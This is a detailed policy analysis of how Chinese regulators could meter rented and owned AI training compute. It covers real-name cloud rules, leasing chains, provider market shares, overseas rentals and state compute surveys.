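| Purpose | Not required; the 2026 draft would add scope of use for hosting | The nature of transactions affects the check | Training of certain large models, in the 2024 proposal |
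| Usage threshold | None; the duty applies to every customer | None for the basic check | A compute threshold, in Egan and Heim's proposal |
| Reports to government | Signs of fraud, and help with investigations | Suspicious transactions | High-risk customers, or certain training runs by foreign customers |

China's system thus covers far more cloud customers than Egan and Heim's would, but it collects much less about each large one. Collecting more about large customers is probably easier than extending a narrower system to more customers, because the account, the verified name and the power to refuse service already exist. Beijing could require only customers that order more than, say, 1,000 accelerators to disclose their beneficial owners and state their purpose. There would be few of them, and Alibaba's order form for clusters would be a natural place to ask.

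Officials could also get ownership information from banks, since the rent has to come from someone's bank account. The fraud law already requires company registries to help banks identify beneficial owners, and it sets up a system for sharing information about corporate accounts. Extending that system to cloud customers would require a further legal step.

### How the identity record can be wrong

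When an account is borrowed or sold, one party passes the identity check and another uses the account. Article 31 of the fraud law prohibits selling, renting or lending internet accounts, and helping others to pass verification. Sellers and lenders can lose their illegal income and be fined one to ten times that amount. If they made less than 20,000 yuan, the fine is up to 200,000 yuan. Serious cases can bring up to 15 days' detention.

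The provider's records may show the switch, for example if the contact details change, the payments come from an unrelated company, or an account that hosted a small website for years suddenly orders a cluster. Such switches are probably a bigger problem for small rentals than for large training runs, because a customer that orders 1,000 accelerators usually has to deal with the provider's staff.

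A shell company's registration is genuine, but the company is a front for somebody else. It may be only weeks old, have hardly any employees, and share an address or legal representative with other customers. Cloud providers can see only some of these signs. The company registry, the tax authorities and the social insurance office have the rest, so a regulator would need to combine their records before the cluster starts running.

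**Affiliates.** A group can rent through several subsidiaries without giving false information. Suppose ten subsidiaries each rent 1,000 accelerators for 30 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, each uses about a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, and together they reach it. Developers can save a partly trained model and continue training it elsewhere, so the subsidiaries could take turns on a single model.

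If a group rented compute through several affiliates, the real-name records would be correct, but only ownership data would show the group's total. Affiliates are harder to deal with than stolen identities because many groups have ordinary tax or management reasons for dividing their business among them. A limit would have to apply to the whole group from the start.

As in the subletting chains described earlier, when a reseller registers as the customer, the developer doesn't appear in the provider's records, even if the reseller is fully licensed and honest. Besides the reseller's invoices, one sign of reselling would be unrelated teams logging in to different parts of the same cluster.

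Article 12 of China's fraud law already provides a model for this problem. It covers the SIM cards inside connected devices such as meters and trackers. A company that buys these cards and sells devices containing them must verify its own customers, then send their identities, along with its sales volume and remaining stock, to the telecom operator that issued the cards. The operator must assess the risk of each buyer beforehand and restrict where and how the cards work.

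A similar rule for compute would require resellers to report each final customer and its card-hours to the owner of the machines. Resellers would have reason to resist, because the owner could use the reports to sell directly to their customers. Sending the reports to MIIT instead would avoid this, but the ministry would then have to check them against the owners' figures.

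## How much rented compute passes through the large providers

A reporting rule for sellers and resellers would be easier to run if a few companies made most of the sales. Market-share tables suggest they do, with Alibaba well ahead in most of them. But the tables measure different things, none measures training compute, and they contain little information about the companies that rent machines to the cloud providers.

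### The published market shares

The broadest figures cover all cloud infrastructure, whether or not customers use it for AI. *Mainland China Cloud Infrastructure Spending Rises 26% in Q4 2025* (2026), from the market research firm Omdia, puts spending in that quarter at $14.7 billion, with 37 per cent going to Alibaba, 17 per cent to Huawei and about 10 per cent to Tencent. The three companies' combined share rose from 61 to 64 per cent during the year, judging by first-quarter figures from Canalys, now part of Omdia. Gartner, another research firm, estimates that Alibaba had 32.8 per cent of infrastructure rental in 2025, up from 30.1 per cent in 2024, according to China Innovation Watch's *Alibaba Cloud’s China IaaS share hits 32.8% on AI demand* (2026).

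Omdia also counts AI cloud services separately. Alibaba Cloud reported the results for 2025 (阿里云, 2026). The market was worth 56.7 billion yuan, and Alibaba's share was 38.1 per cent, up from 35.8 per cent in the first half of the year and more than the next three companies combined. About 39.2 billion yuan of the total was for AI infrastructure, meaning GPUs with their storage and networks, and Alibaba had 38.6 per cent of that. Its announcement doesn't give any competitor's share.

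IDC's figures for AI infrastructure are less lopsided. China Innovation Watch's *China AI IaaS spend jumps 165%* (2025) reports shares of 23 per cent for Alibaba, 10 per cent for Huawei and 9 per cent for Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. The article says these shares are for the second half of 2024, but the revenue it gives for Alibaba fits a share of the full-year market better. If Omdia and IDC used the same definition, Alibaba's AI infrastructure revenue must have tripled between 2024 and 2025. That is possible in a market growing this fast, but different definitions probably explain part of the gap.

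Volcano Engine ranks first by both tokens and revenue in IDC's count of model services, which let customers pay to use finished models. Yicai Global (2025) reported that Volcano Engine had 49 per cent of tokens in the first half of 2025, Alibaba 27 per cent and Baidu 17 per cent. Cheng's *How ByteDance’s Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China’s MaaS market* gives Volcano Engine's share for the full year as 49.5 per cent.

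| Count | Period | Leading shares | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia, cloud infrastructure | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Alibaba 37%, Huawei 17%, Tencent about 10% | Revenue from rented machines and the software platforms on them |
| Gartner, infrastructure rental | 2025 | Alibaba 32.8% | Revenue from rented infrastructure of all kinds |
| Omdia, AI cloud | 2025 | Alibaba 38.1% | Revenue from AI infrastructure and model services |
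| IDC, AI infrastructure | Probably 2024 | Alibaba 23%, Huawei 10%, Volcano Engine 9% | Revenue from rented AI infrastructure |
| IDC, tokens | First half of 2025 | Volcano Engine 49%, Alibaba 27%, Baidu 17% | Output of finished models sold to outside customers |

### Why none of these figures measures training compute

AI made up just over a third of rented computing power in the first half of 2025, according to IDC figures published by Tencent Cloud. A company could therefore rank highly in the general cloud tables by hosting websites and databases, without renting out any large training clusters.

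The AI tables come closer, but they measure revenue, which depends on prices as well as quantities. Yanxia Lu of IDC reports that Volcano Engine sold almost half of the tokens on public clouds in 2025 but earned just over 40 per cent of the revenue. If it also undercuts competitors on rented accelerators, its share of revenue understates its share of compute.

Token counts have a more basic flaw for this purpose, because they record only inference. A developer could rent 10,000 accelerators for half a year to train a model and add nothing to the count until someone used it. The count also leaves out ByteDance's own applications, including its chatbot Doubao, so Volcano Engine's 49 per cent isn't its share of all inference.

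The published figure closest to rented training comes from IDC. According to Stock News' *IDC*, an October 2025 summary of the firm's research, customers spent 16.68 billion yuan on infrastructure for generative AI in the first half of 2025, and 58 per cent of that, or about 9.7 billion yuan, went to training. That share is much larger than the 27.4 per cent that IDC forecast for training in all of China's AI compute in 2025. One possible reason is that the forecast includes machines that companies own and use to run their products.

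But the 9.7 billion yuan includes small jobs as well as large ones, and the summary doesn't divide it among the sellers. IDC also expects industry customers to focus on adjusting and running existing models. A regulator interested in the largest training runs would therefore want the number of accelerators in each order, which none of the research firms publishes.

### Huawei and the state telecom operators

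A regulator that chose its five companies from the token table would miss Huawei and China Telecom. Lu's top five by tokens for 2025 are Volcano Engine, Alibaba, Baidu, the start-up SiliconFlow and China Mobile. But Huawei ranks second in both Omdia's general cloud table and IDC's AI infrastructure table, and it makes accelerators as well as renting them out.

In its review of the public cloud market, IDC groups Huawei with China Telecom and China Mobile. These companies have their own data centres and can also schedule work across other companies' platforms, and IDC writes that they rank securely in the top five. Their customers include government bodies, state enterprises and banks, which want strong security and local service.

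They are stronger still in hybrid cloud, which combines a customer's private systems with a public cloud. IDC ranked Huawei first, China Telecom second and Alibaba third in that market in the second half of 2025, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The ranking doesn't measure shares of rented compute, because hardware accounted for 45.9 billion yuan of the 101.5 billion yuan market, and a customer that buys hardware for its own premises is not renting it.

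Among the telecom operators, China Telecom uses a platform called Xirang to supply computing across regions and industries, and China Unicom has its own scheduling platform. If such a platform places a customer's job on another company's machines, the operator may hold the customer's record even though it owns none of the chips. The operators are also state companies, so Beijing could probably get their cooperation more easily than that of a private cloud provider. If they were left out, a developer that reached a limit at Alibaba would have an obvious alternative.

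The safest list would combine the leading companies from all the tables: Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, Volcano Engine, Baidu and the three state operators. That makes eight instead of five, still few enough for a ministry to deal with individually.

### The leasing firms beneath the clouds

Cloud providers rent some of the accelerators they use from compute leasing firms. Leasing has become a large business, although its size is uncertain. CAICT estimates that the compute leasing market was worth 68 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, up 62 per cent on a year earlier, according to 聯合新聞網's *量價齊升 陸算力租賃Q1業績狂飆*. CAICT expects more than 260 billion yuan for the full year.

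These numbers are hard to reconcile with the cloud tables. Growth of 62 per cent implies about 42 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2025, which is more than Omdia counted for AI infrastructure in all of 2025. IDC had earlier forecast $7.95 billion, or roughly 57 billion yuan, for AI computing services in 2025.

CAICT may be counting more than Omdia does. It puts all infrastructure rental in 2025 at 520.9 billion yuan, according to *中国云计算市场规模3年后或突破2.5万亿，结构持续优化* (桐欣, 2026). Omdia's fourth-quarter figure, multiplied by four, is only about 400 billion yuan, even though Omdia includes software platforms that CAICT counts separately. The leasing total may also include rentals of ordinary processors and double counting along rental chains. It is therefore better evidence of fast growth than of how much compute bypasses the cloud providers.

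The number of leasing firms is also uncertain. The same news report cites a financial data service that classes 176 listed companies under compute leasing, with combined net profits of 24.9 billion yuan in the quarter. The category is meant for investors, so many of these companies probably have other businesses, and it excludes unlisted firms.

Two contracts give a better idea of the scale. Litong Electronics (利通電子) has a three-year agreement with Tencent worth 5 billion yuan. In 2026, Dongyangguang, a listed technology company, announced that its computing subsidiary had signed a five-year framework contract with an unnamed "Company A" for an estimated 16 to 19 billion yuan. 聯合新聞網 described it as the largest single order that a private Chinese computing company had made public that year. Dongyangguang warned that policy changes, trouble raising funds or problems carrying out the contract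 could still affect it.

Neither report gives the number of accelerators, but rents allow a rough estimate. SMM, a price-reporting firm, quotes an average of 42,500 yuan a month for a server with eight Nvidia H20 chips in the Beijing region. A server with the more powerful H200 can cost up to 105,000 yuan a month (高, 2026, *AI淘金潮下，算力租赁到底有多赚钱？*). At those prices, and with eight cards per server, Company A would be renting between 20,000 and 60,000 accelerators, and Tencent between 10,000 and 26,000. A five-year customer would normally get a discount, which would raise these estimates. Either contract could supply a very large training run if the servers shared a fast network.

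Sellers at the other end of the market pose little risk of hosting one. 高 interviewed a company in Sichuan that rents computing to university researchers, including a group that spent 30,000 yuan on a trial and eventually spent 3 million. Another interviewee used to rent out luxury homes and entered the business in March 2026 after brokering a server deal. SMM describes three H20 servers offered as a single lot for at least three months. A developer would need more than 40 such lots to assemble 1,000 accelerators, and the machines would still not form one cluster.

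Small sellers may also be moving towards inference. The head of computing at the Sichuan company told 高 that inference suits small providers because consumer graphics cards can handle it. So small sellers probably have a smaller share of large-scale training than of rental revenue. The large leasing firms are a bigger problem for metering, because one contract with a developer could put tens of thousands of accelerators outside the cloud providers' records.

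### From the owner of the chips to the developer

The Dongyangguang contract shows how the upper part of a rental chain works. The subsidiary buys the servers, tests them to Company A's specifications and installs them. Once Company A accepts the equipment, the subsidiary maintains it, and Company A pays a monthly fee. Company A may use the machines itself or rent them to others.

A longer chain could begin with an investor. 高's source in Sichuan describes financiers who buy servers and lease them out for three to five years, and says they make the most money in the business. If the company that leases the servers rents them on to a cloud provider, the chain looks like this:

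**investor → leasing firm → cloud provider → developer**

The table follows such a chain, assuming each company does only its own part. The usage entries are inferences from what each company has to do, because the contracts are not public.

| Link | Who holds the customer's name | Who holds the usage record |
|---|---|---|
| Investor to leasing firm | The investor knows the leasing firm | The investor knows the number of servers and the length of the lease |
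| Leasing firm to cloud provider | The leasing firm knows the cloud provider | The leasing firm knows what it delivered and, if it maintains the machines, probably when they were running |
| Cloud provider to developer | The cloud provider has the developer's verified identity | The cloud provider has the card-hours for each account, and job records if the developer uses its training service |
| Developer to its own teams | The developer knows which team is using the cluster | The developer knows what it is training and how efficiently |

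In this chain, the cloud provider is the only seller that has both the developer's name and its card-hours. A regulator that ignored the investor and the leasing firm would lose little except a way to check the cloud provider's report against the number of machines it rented. If the leasing firm rents directly to the developer, the leasing firm has this information instead. Such deals appear to be common, since 聯合新聞網 writes that the leading leasing firms' biggest customers are mostly large internet platforms and AI model companies.

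Stock exchange announcements can reveal a large contract, as Dongyangguang's did, without necessarily naming the customer. A regulator could order the leasing firm to name Company A, or it might learn the name from a bank. One of 高's interviewees explains that long leases help a firm borrow against its GPUs, so the lender probably examines the contract.

Commercial pressure is already shortening some chains of middlemen. SMM reports that a leading cloud provider, while expanding its pool of machines for inference, began to demand a customs declaration and proof of ownership for each server and insisted on signing directly with the owner. Middlemen had typically added 1,000 yuan a month per server, only about 2 per cent of the average H20 rent, which leaves them little margin to pay for extra paperwork. The provider wanted to avoid machines with unclear ownership, but a regulator would want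 much the same documents and could ask cloud providers to collect them for training clusters as well.

Changes in billing could make the records less useful. Some leasing firms have moved from charging by the card-hour to charging a guaranteed basic fee plus a share of revenue when token use exceeds an agreed level. These firms have a reason to count tokens, which gives some information about inference, but less reason to record the hours each card spends on other work. A metering rule would have to require firms to record card-hours even where they no longer bill by them.

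### What developers spend

Spending on rented infrastructure for training generative AI was 10.68 billion yuan in 2024, according to the IDC figures in China Innovation Watch. The 9.7 billion yuan for the first half of 2025 nearly matched that full-year total. IDC initially forecast that training spending would reach 40.87 billion yuan in 2029. It later forecast that the whole AI infrastructure rental market would approach 150 billion yuan that year, with inference taking nearly 80 per cent, which leaves about 30 billion for training. Either forecast would put training spending at around three to four times its 2024 level.

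At the earlier assumed price of 10 yuan per card-hour, 9.7 billion yuan would pay for about 220,000 accelerators running continuously for half a year. The actual number would be lower if customers spent much of the money on storage and networks, or higher if the average price was below 10 yuan. Even so, the estimate suggests that there can be few large customers, since 22 developers with 10,000 accelerators each would account for the whole total.

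It is less clear how many suppliers each developer uses. Alibaba's records would cover all the compute rented by a developer that uses only Alibaba, but no single company's records would be complete for a developer that divides its work among Alibaba, Huawei and a leasing firm. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese model developers, have issued listing prospectuses. A breakdown of compute purchases by supplier in such documents would help answer the question for similar companies, but not for private developers or for large groups that train on their own machines.

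Contract terms probably limit how often developers switch sellers. 高 reports that high-end cards for training are generally rented on contracts of one to three years. A regulator could therefore keep a fairly stable list of large customers and the sellers they depend on. However, IDC found that some smaller sellers had defaulted on large orders and effectively left the market, so their past records could be hard to recover.

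### How much the top five would cover

No published figure gives the five largest sellers' share of rented AI compute, but the tables set some limits. In IDC's AI infrastructure count, the top three have 42 per cent. The third has 9 per cent, and the fourth and fifth cannot have more, so the top five have at most 60 per cent. The limit is higher in Omdia's AI cloud count, where Alibaba's 38.1 per cent exceeds the next three combined. The top four therefore have less than 76.2 per cent, and since the fifth cannot be larger than the fourth, the top five have less than 89 per cent.

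A reasonable working range for the top five providers' combined share is 50 to 80 per cent of the market that these research firms count. The lower end is near the middle of the range consistent with IDC's older market shares. The upper end assumes that the market has since become more concentrated, as IDC believes, and that Omdia's figures are more accurate.

The next adjustment is for leasing firms and small platforms that rent to final customers but are missing from the counts. Nobody has published their sales to final customers separately. If these sales add nothing to the market, the top five's share stays at 50 to 80 per cent. If they add half as much again, it falls to between 33 and 53 per cent. Supervising the five companies would therefore cover **roughly a third to four-fifths of rented AI compute by value**. This estimate assumes that revenue is a fair proxy for compute and that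 the five companies' records include the clusters they rent in and sell on. It excludes the accelerators they use for their own models.

The top five's share would be less than a fifth if the whole leasing market, as CAICT measures it, served final customers outside the large clouds. That is unlikely, because some of the leasing firms' largest customers are the internet platforms that own those clouds, as in Litong's deal with Tencent. For large training runs, the share may be towards the upper end of the range, since few sellers can supply thousands of accelerators on one network, but a handful of direct contracts the size of Dongyangguang's would be enough to lower it.

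A size threshold would therefore work better than a fixed list of five. MIIT could supervise the eight large companies and also require any other seller to report a rental of more than, say, 1,000 accelerators. It would then have to look for leasing firms that failed to report, for example by comparing the contracts that publicly traded leasing firms announce with the suppliers that the large clouds declare. A contract for 20,000 accelerators that matched no cloud provider's list would suggest either a direct rental or a customer that wanted the machines for itself.

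## Compute that the rental rules do not reach

A company that trains a model on its own accelerators needs no B11 licence for that work and has no customer to register, so a meter would miss this compute even if every seller in China followed the rental rules. The gap matters most at the big cloud groups, which rent out compute and are also leading model developers. It also includes other developers' own machines, private clusters at state firms and universities, and compute rented abroad.

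### The cloud groups' own training

Neither the licensing rules nor the real-name rules require cloud providers to record the compute they use for their own models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Tencent's Hunyuan, ByteDance's Doubao and Baidu's Ernie. Alibaba has an order form, a verified name and a bill when a start-up rents 1,000 accelerators, but it may have only an internal booking when its Qwen team uses the same number in the same building. Its licence doesn't require a booking either, because it covers what the company sells.

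Some in-house training does leave a rental record. If Tencent trains Hunyuan on servers it leases from Litong, Litong is the seller and Tencent is the final customer, so the meter would show Tencent's name and the number of machines. But Litong could hardly tell whether Tencent was training its own model or renting the machines to someone else, so a regulator would have to ask Tencent.

The size of the groups' training clusters is not public, and spending is a poor proxy for it. Goldman Sachs projected that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would make about $102 billion (roughly 700 billion yuan) of capital investments in 2026 (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). According to Omdia, sellers earned a total of 39.2 billion yuan from rented AI infrastructure in 2025. Even if that market tripled in 2026, it would equal only about a sixth of the four groups' projected investment.

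This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the groups build a great deal for purposes other than renting out accelerators. The investment includes buildings, ordinary servers and long-lived equipment, and a company building ahead of demand would show a similar gap. Alibaba's own accounts look different. Hürriyet Daily News reports that it invested 50.5 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026 and earned nearly 61 billion from AI cloud and compute services, so outside customers could account for much of what it builds.

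A regulator could get a closer estimate of a group's own use by subtracting the card-hours it rents out from the total it has available. A group with 300,000 accelerators has 216 million card-hours available in a 30-day month. If it rented out 90 million, its own teams can have used at most 126 million. This is only an upper limit, because the remainder would include inference and idle machines. It also depends on an honest inventory, including any machines the group leases from others. Still, a group could lower the figure only by hiding accelerators or overstating its rentals, and officials could check the rentals against its customers' invoices.

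### Developers with their own machines

DeepSeek is the best-known Chinese developer that trains on its own machines. It is unclear how many it has today, but 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* cites DeepSeek's claim to have trained the model that made it famous in January 2025 for $6 million. At the 10 yuan per card-hour assumed earlier, that would pay for about 4 million card-hours, or 2,000 accelerators (about 250 servers) running for almost three months. The price is an assumption, and the $6 million may not include everything DeepSeek spent on research. Even so, a company with about 250 servers could apparently produce an important model without renting any compute.

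A developer that puts its servers in somebody else's data centre is buying server hosting, so the data centre's operator needs a licence and has to know who the developer is. The operator would know how much space the developer took and probably how much electricity the servers used, but not the card-hours. A developer that keeps its servers in its own building leaves no such record.

A regulator could also get information from the chip supplier. DeepSeek and Zhipu have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Huawei presumably knows what it delivered, and a regulator could use that information to calculate an upper limit on how much computing those processors could do.

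### Private clusters at state firms and universities

As with other one-off deliveries, a private cluster that a contractor hands over to a state firm or university involves no rental. The total size of such clusters is unknown.

Some research computing is growing quickly. The Star's *China doubles ‘AI for science’ computing scale in two months* (2026) describes a new cluster with domestic chips, networking and software, which its builders intend for scientific researchers' most critical work. The rental rules would probably apply to such a cluster only if its owner charged outside laboratories for access.

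Beijing should find these owners easier to question than private developers, because they answer to ministries, local governments or state-asset authorities that can order an inventory. But each authority would count the compute at its own institutions, and somebody would have to convert the results to the same units and combine them.

### Compute rented abroad

Chinese developers rent overseas because American rules bar Nvidia from selling them its best chips but, until November 2026, did little to stop them from using those chips in another country. 80,000 Hours describes a 2025 case in which four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. Sending the training data over the internet could have taken months, so they carried it in suitcases, each with 15 hard drives. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it.

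At eight accelerators per server, that would be 2,400 accelerators, rented without any Chinese seller or mainland account. Officials in Beijing might first learn of the model when the developer filed it for public release. Because China controls foreign exchange, a bank could notice the rent payments, but not if an overseas subsidiary made them.

The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated in November 2026 that Chinese companies' overseas rentals supplied about a fifth of China's compute. It put the share at a third for compute that China can use to train the most advanced models. Both estimates are in "H100-equivalents", which express each chip's rated speed as a multiple of Nvidia's H100. The second share is higher because ChinaTalk counted only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as large enough for such training, and foreign data centres have more of their chips in big clusters than Chinese ones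 do.

In October, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, projected that overseas rental would reach roughly a third of China's compute by the end of 2027. IFP counted Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. The Russian trade site ServerNews, relaying the South China Morning Post, gives the underlying numbers.

| Estimate | Rented abroad, in H100-equivalents | Total, in H100-equivalents | Rented share |
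|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, all compute, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | About 6 million, implied by the share | About a fifth |
| ChinaTalk, usable for frontier training, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | About 3.6 million, implied by the share | About a third |
| IFP, all compute, 2026 | 1 million | 4.6 million | 22% |
| IFP, all compute, end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32% |

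The two sources nearly agree about 2026. Both give a figure of a third, but ChinaTalk's is a share of large clusters now, while IFP's is a share of all compute a year later. IFP made its projection before the new American limits, and rented compute may never reach 2.8 million if Washington enforces them.

Neither estimate is precise. In April, ChinaTalk put the rented share at more than a third. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips from every source ChinaTalk could identify and reached a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague separately estimated how much compute Chinese models needed and reached almost the same total. But ChinaTalk expected its chip count to be right only within an order of magnitude, and named overseas access as one of the two largest unknowns. ChinaTalk's implied total has since doubled, which explains why the rented share fell even though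 the rented amount apparently did not. King's (2026) *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* found that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding over 60 per cent to China's compute, which would make rental more than 37 per cent of the total.

ChinaTalk calculates that three sites in Johor, Malaysia, have roughly 94 per cent of the overseas compute that the research group Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. A Malaysian regulator could therefore count much of the known capacity by visiting a few buildings. Beijing's own licences give it no such access, so it would have to ask the developers or the Malaysian government.

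The US government may know more than the Chinese government about some of these rentals. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the United States may have left cloud access unregulated partly because this let it observe Chinese companies' activities. Under the new American rule, foreign data centres also have a strong reason to ask who ultimately owns their customers, but the Chinese government would learn the answers only if someone shared them.

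### Whether the American limits bring training home

The new limits should push some training back to China, though not necessarily onto rented machines. The limits affect companies differently. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres, while other developers combine Nvidia chips with domestic hardware.

Alibaba can replace some of that capacity with its own machines. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that Alibaba will increasingly train Qwen on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, and that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips. According to a Reuters report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026), Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and services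 in 2027 and may move up to half of that to Chinese suppliers. ByteDance plans to spend more on chips it designs itself. If these companies bring computing home from rented foreign servers, most of it would no longer appear in any rental provider's records.

Smaller developers have less choice. VOA cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations as saying that losing all overseas compute could lengthen the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Moonshot would then probably have to rent more compute in China, where a licensed seller would record its name. MiniMax already leases compute in China and abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

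But the clouds may not have enough compute to rent to them. Tom's Hardware puts the supply of Chinese AI chips in 2026 at up to 3.5 million, including about 1 million made overseas, and demand at well over 5 million. A cloud group short of chips would be tempted to serve its own model team first. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule leaves everyone with less advanced compute, so some training will happen later or not at all.

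Developers can also rent from other foreign providers. Before the rule, Moonshot held talks in Europe about clusters of at least 8,000 accelerators, mainly for inference, although Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that the company also asked about training capacity. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told Hindustan Times that middlemen might lease machines in Japan or Kazakhstan. ChinaTalk notes that the rule does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, though it expects this to be clarified.

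Under a Chinese meter, rented compute would probably grow slightly and company-owned compute would grow more. The company-owned machines would at least be on Chinese territory, where officials can inspect them.

### What the rules cover

The table adds ordinary mainland rental for comparison. "Licence" means a B11 licence for the activity in that row, not one the company holds for another activity.

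| Category | Does a licence apply? | Is there a real-name record? | Who could supply usage data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental from a mainland cloud or leasing firm | Yes, in principle | Yes, for the direct customer | The seller, plus any reseller |
| A cloud group training on its own machines | No | No | The group itself |
| A cloud group training on leased machines | Yes, for the leasing firm | Yes, in the group's name | The leasing firm for quantity, the group for purpose |
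| A developer's own servers in a commercial data centre | Yes, for the data centre | Yes, as a hosting customer | The developer; the data centre has only space and probably electricity |
| A developer's own servers in its own building | No | No | The developer |
| A private cluster at a state firm or university | No, after a full handover and if only the owner uses it | No | The owner, or the authority above it |
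| Rental from a foreign data centre | No | No mainland record | The foreign landlord or the developer |

A Chinese cloud provider's overseas region falls between the first and last rows. The company would have the account and the usage data, as with Alibaba's Hong Kong region, and Beijing could order it to hand them over, subject to the law where the machines are.

### Asking the large firms directly

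Beijing could skip the rental rules and ask the cloud groups and main developers what they train, and they would find it hard to refuse. Institute for Progress notes that Chinese regulators have already banned purchases of Nvidia's H20 and RTX Pro 6000D, and 80,000 Hours reports that Beijing told AI companies to hold off on buying the H200. Tom's Hardware reports that about 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong while Beijing withholds approval for large imports.

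These orders show that the firms obey, but a purchase ban is easier to check than a limit on training, because shipments must pass through customs while an in-house training run needs no permission once the accelerators are installed. Some H200s get past even the import restrictions, arriving in small quantities through intermediaries, according to Tom's Hardware.

The quickest administrative route would be for MIIT or the Cyberspace Administration to ask each company informally. To get regular reports, MIIT could order B11 licensees to declare all their accelerators, including those for their own use. The cloud groups hold these licences, although they could argue that in-house training falls outside the licensed business. A developer that rents nothing out may have no B11 licence, in which case MIIT would need another basis for asking it to report.

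An official survey under China's Statistics Law could cover both. Companies must answer truthfully, but the law restricts identifiable answers to statistical use, so a survey would suit measuring capacity better than enforcing a cap on a named developer. The National Integrated Computing Network, which RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes as a plan to pool computing across public and private data centres, might produce more frequent data, but a company can offer spare machines to a network without disclosing how it uses the rest. Legally requiring companies to report each large training run would probably take a new regulation, perhaps under the Cybersecurity Law's new article on AI.

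"A handful of firms" may also be too optimistic. It is fair if officials care only about clusters of tens of thousands of accelerators. China has 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 chips each, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), and some owners presumably have several. The list of owners would be longer at 2,000 accelerators, roughly the size in the DeepSeek example, but nobody seems to know how long.

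The bigger problem is that a developer reporting on itself has no counterparty. If a landlord understates a rental by a million card-hours, the figure conflicts with its invoice and with the customer's payment and records. A developer that leaves a run out of its report only has to keep its own logs consistent. The developer also has more to lose if a cap stops the job. A landlord might protect a valuable customer, but it can rent to somebody else, while the developer would lose the model. A landlord can also cut off a tenant that breaks a limit, whereas a developer would have to stop itself.

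One advantage of self-reports is that the developer knows what the job is for and how efficiently it runs. DeepSeek showed how detailed such records can be in December 2026, when, according to Freedom Bunker, it published two hours of live data from a model running on Huawei and Nvidia chips. However, the data covered inference, and DeepSeek chose the two hours. A regulator would need the complete logs or the right to choose the hours itself.

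Cloud groups would report both their tenants' training runs and their own. Alibaba, for example, would report the runs of Qwen and of tenants, some of which compete with Qwen, and it would have more reason to be exact about the tenants' runs than about its own. MIIT could reduce this conflict of interest by requiring the group's model team to book machines through the same system as outside customers, with an account and a card-hour record, even if no money changed hands.

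Smuggled chips give companies another reason to leave hardware off an inventory. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China in violation of American export controls by the end of 2025. A company that owned some might not fear punishment from the Chinese government, but it would worry that the list could leak to the American government. Domestic chips don't carry that risk, and officials could check a developer's inventory against the chipmaker's deliveries. This check is weaker for Alibaba's T-Head chips, because the designer and the user belong to the same group. The nearest independent count would come from the factory that made the chips.

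## What the state already measures

Chinese officials already collect some of the inventories they would need to check a developer's own figures. Ministries survey data centres, an automated system links all 31 provinces to a national platform, and a separate scheme gives computing resources their own identifiers. Most of these records describe how much compute exists rather than who uses it. The clearest exception is a platform in the city of Xiamen. Its technical specification requires daily figures on what each named customer rents.

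### The national total

MIIT put China's AI compute at 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146 per cent on a year earlier, according to Yicai. One EFLOPS is 10^18 FLOP per second. The figure appears to be the combined rated speed of the installed chips, whether busy or idle.

Rated speed depends on the number format. In its plan for 2024 and 2025, Shenzhen states AI compute in a 16-bit format, general-purpose compute in 32-bit and supercomputing in 64-bit. MIIT probably follows the same convention. If so, the national total equals about 2.6 million Nvidia H100s, each of which performs roughly 10^15 16-bit operations per second.

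That is less than outside researchers estimate. The ChinaTalk and IFP estimates described earlier imply about 4.8 million and 3.6 million H100-equivalents inside China, after subtracting the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Owners of smuggled chips may be keeping them out of the official count, or the outside estimates may be too high. If the gap persisted as those estimates improved, that would suggest the official count is incomplete.

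The national total gives very little information about any single training run. A developer would need about 10 EFLOPS of rated capacity, or 0.4 per cent of the total, to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation. China added about 400 EFLOPS, 40 times as much, between June and September.

### Surveys of data centres

Officials have also collected figures for individual sites. *上海市经济信息化委关于开展 2024 年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (上海市经济和信息化委员会, 2025), a notice from Shanghai's economy and informatization commission, required every computing centre in the city with more than 100 standard racks to register on the China Computing Power Platform, the national platform for computing data, by 13 January 2025. The registration was part of a national MIIT survey.

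A standard rack in this survey means 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is 250 kilowatts. A server with eight powerful accelerators can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a site with only 200 accelerators could reach the threshold. Any site large enough for a frontier training run would be far above it.

Within months, the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration jointly launched a broader survey. Shanghai's notice for it, *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025), required companies to report facilities that were running, under construction or planned. Companies had to give each facility's computing capacity, number of chips, share of chips made in China, investment and energy efficiency.

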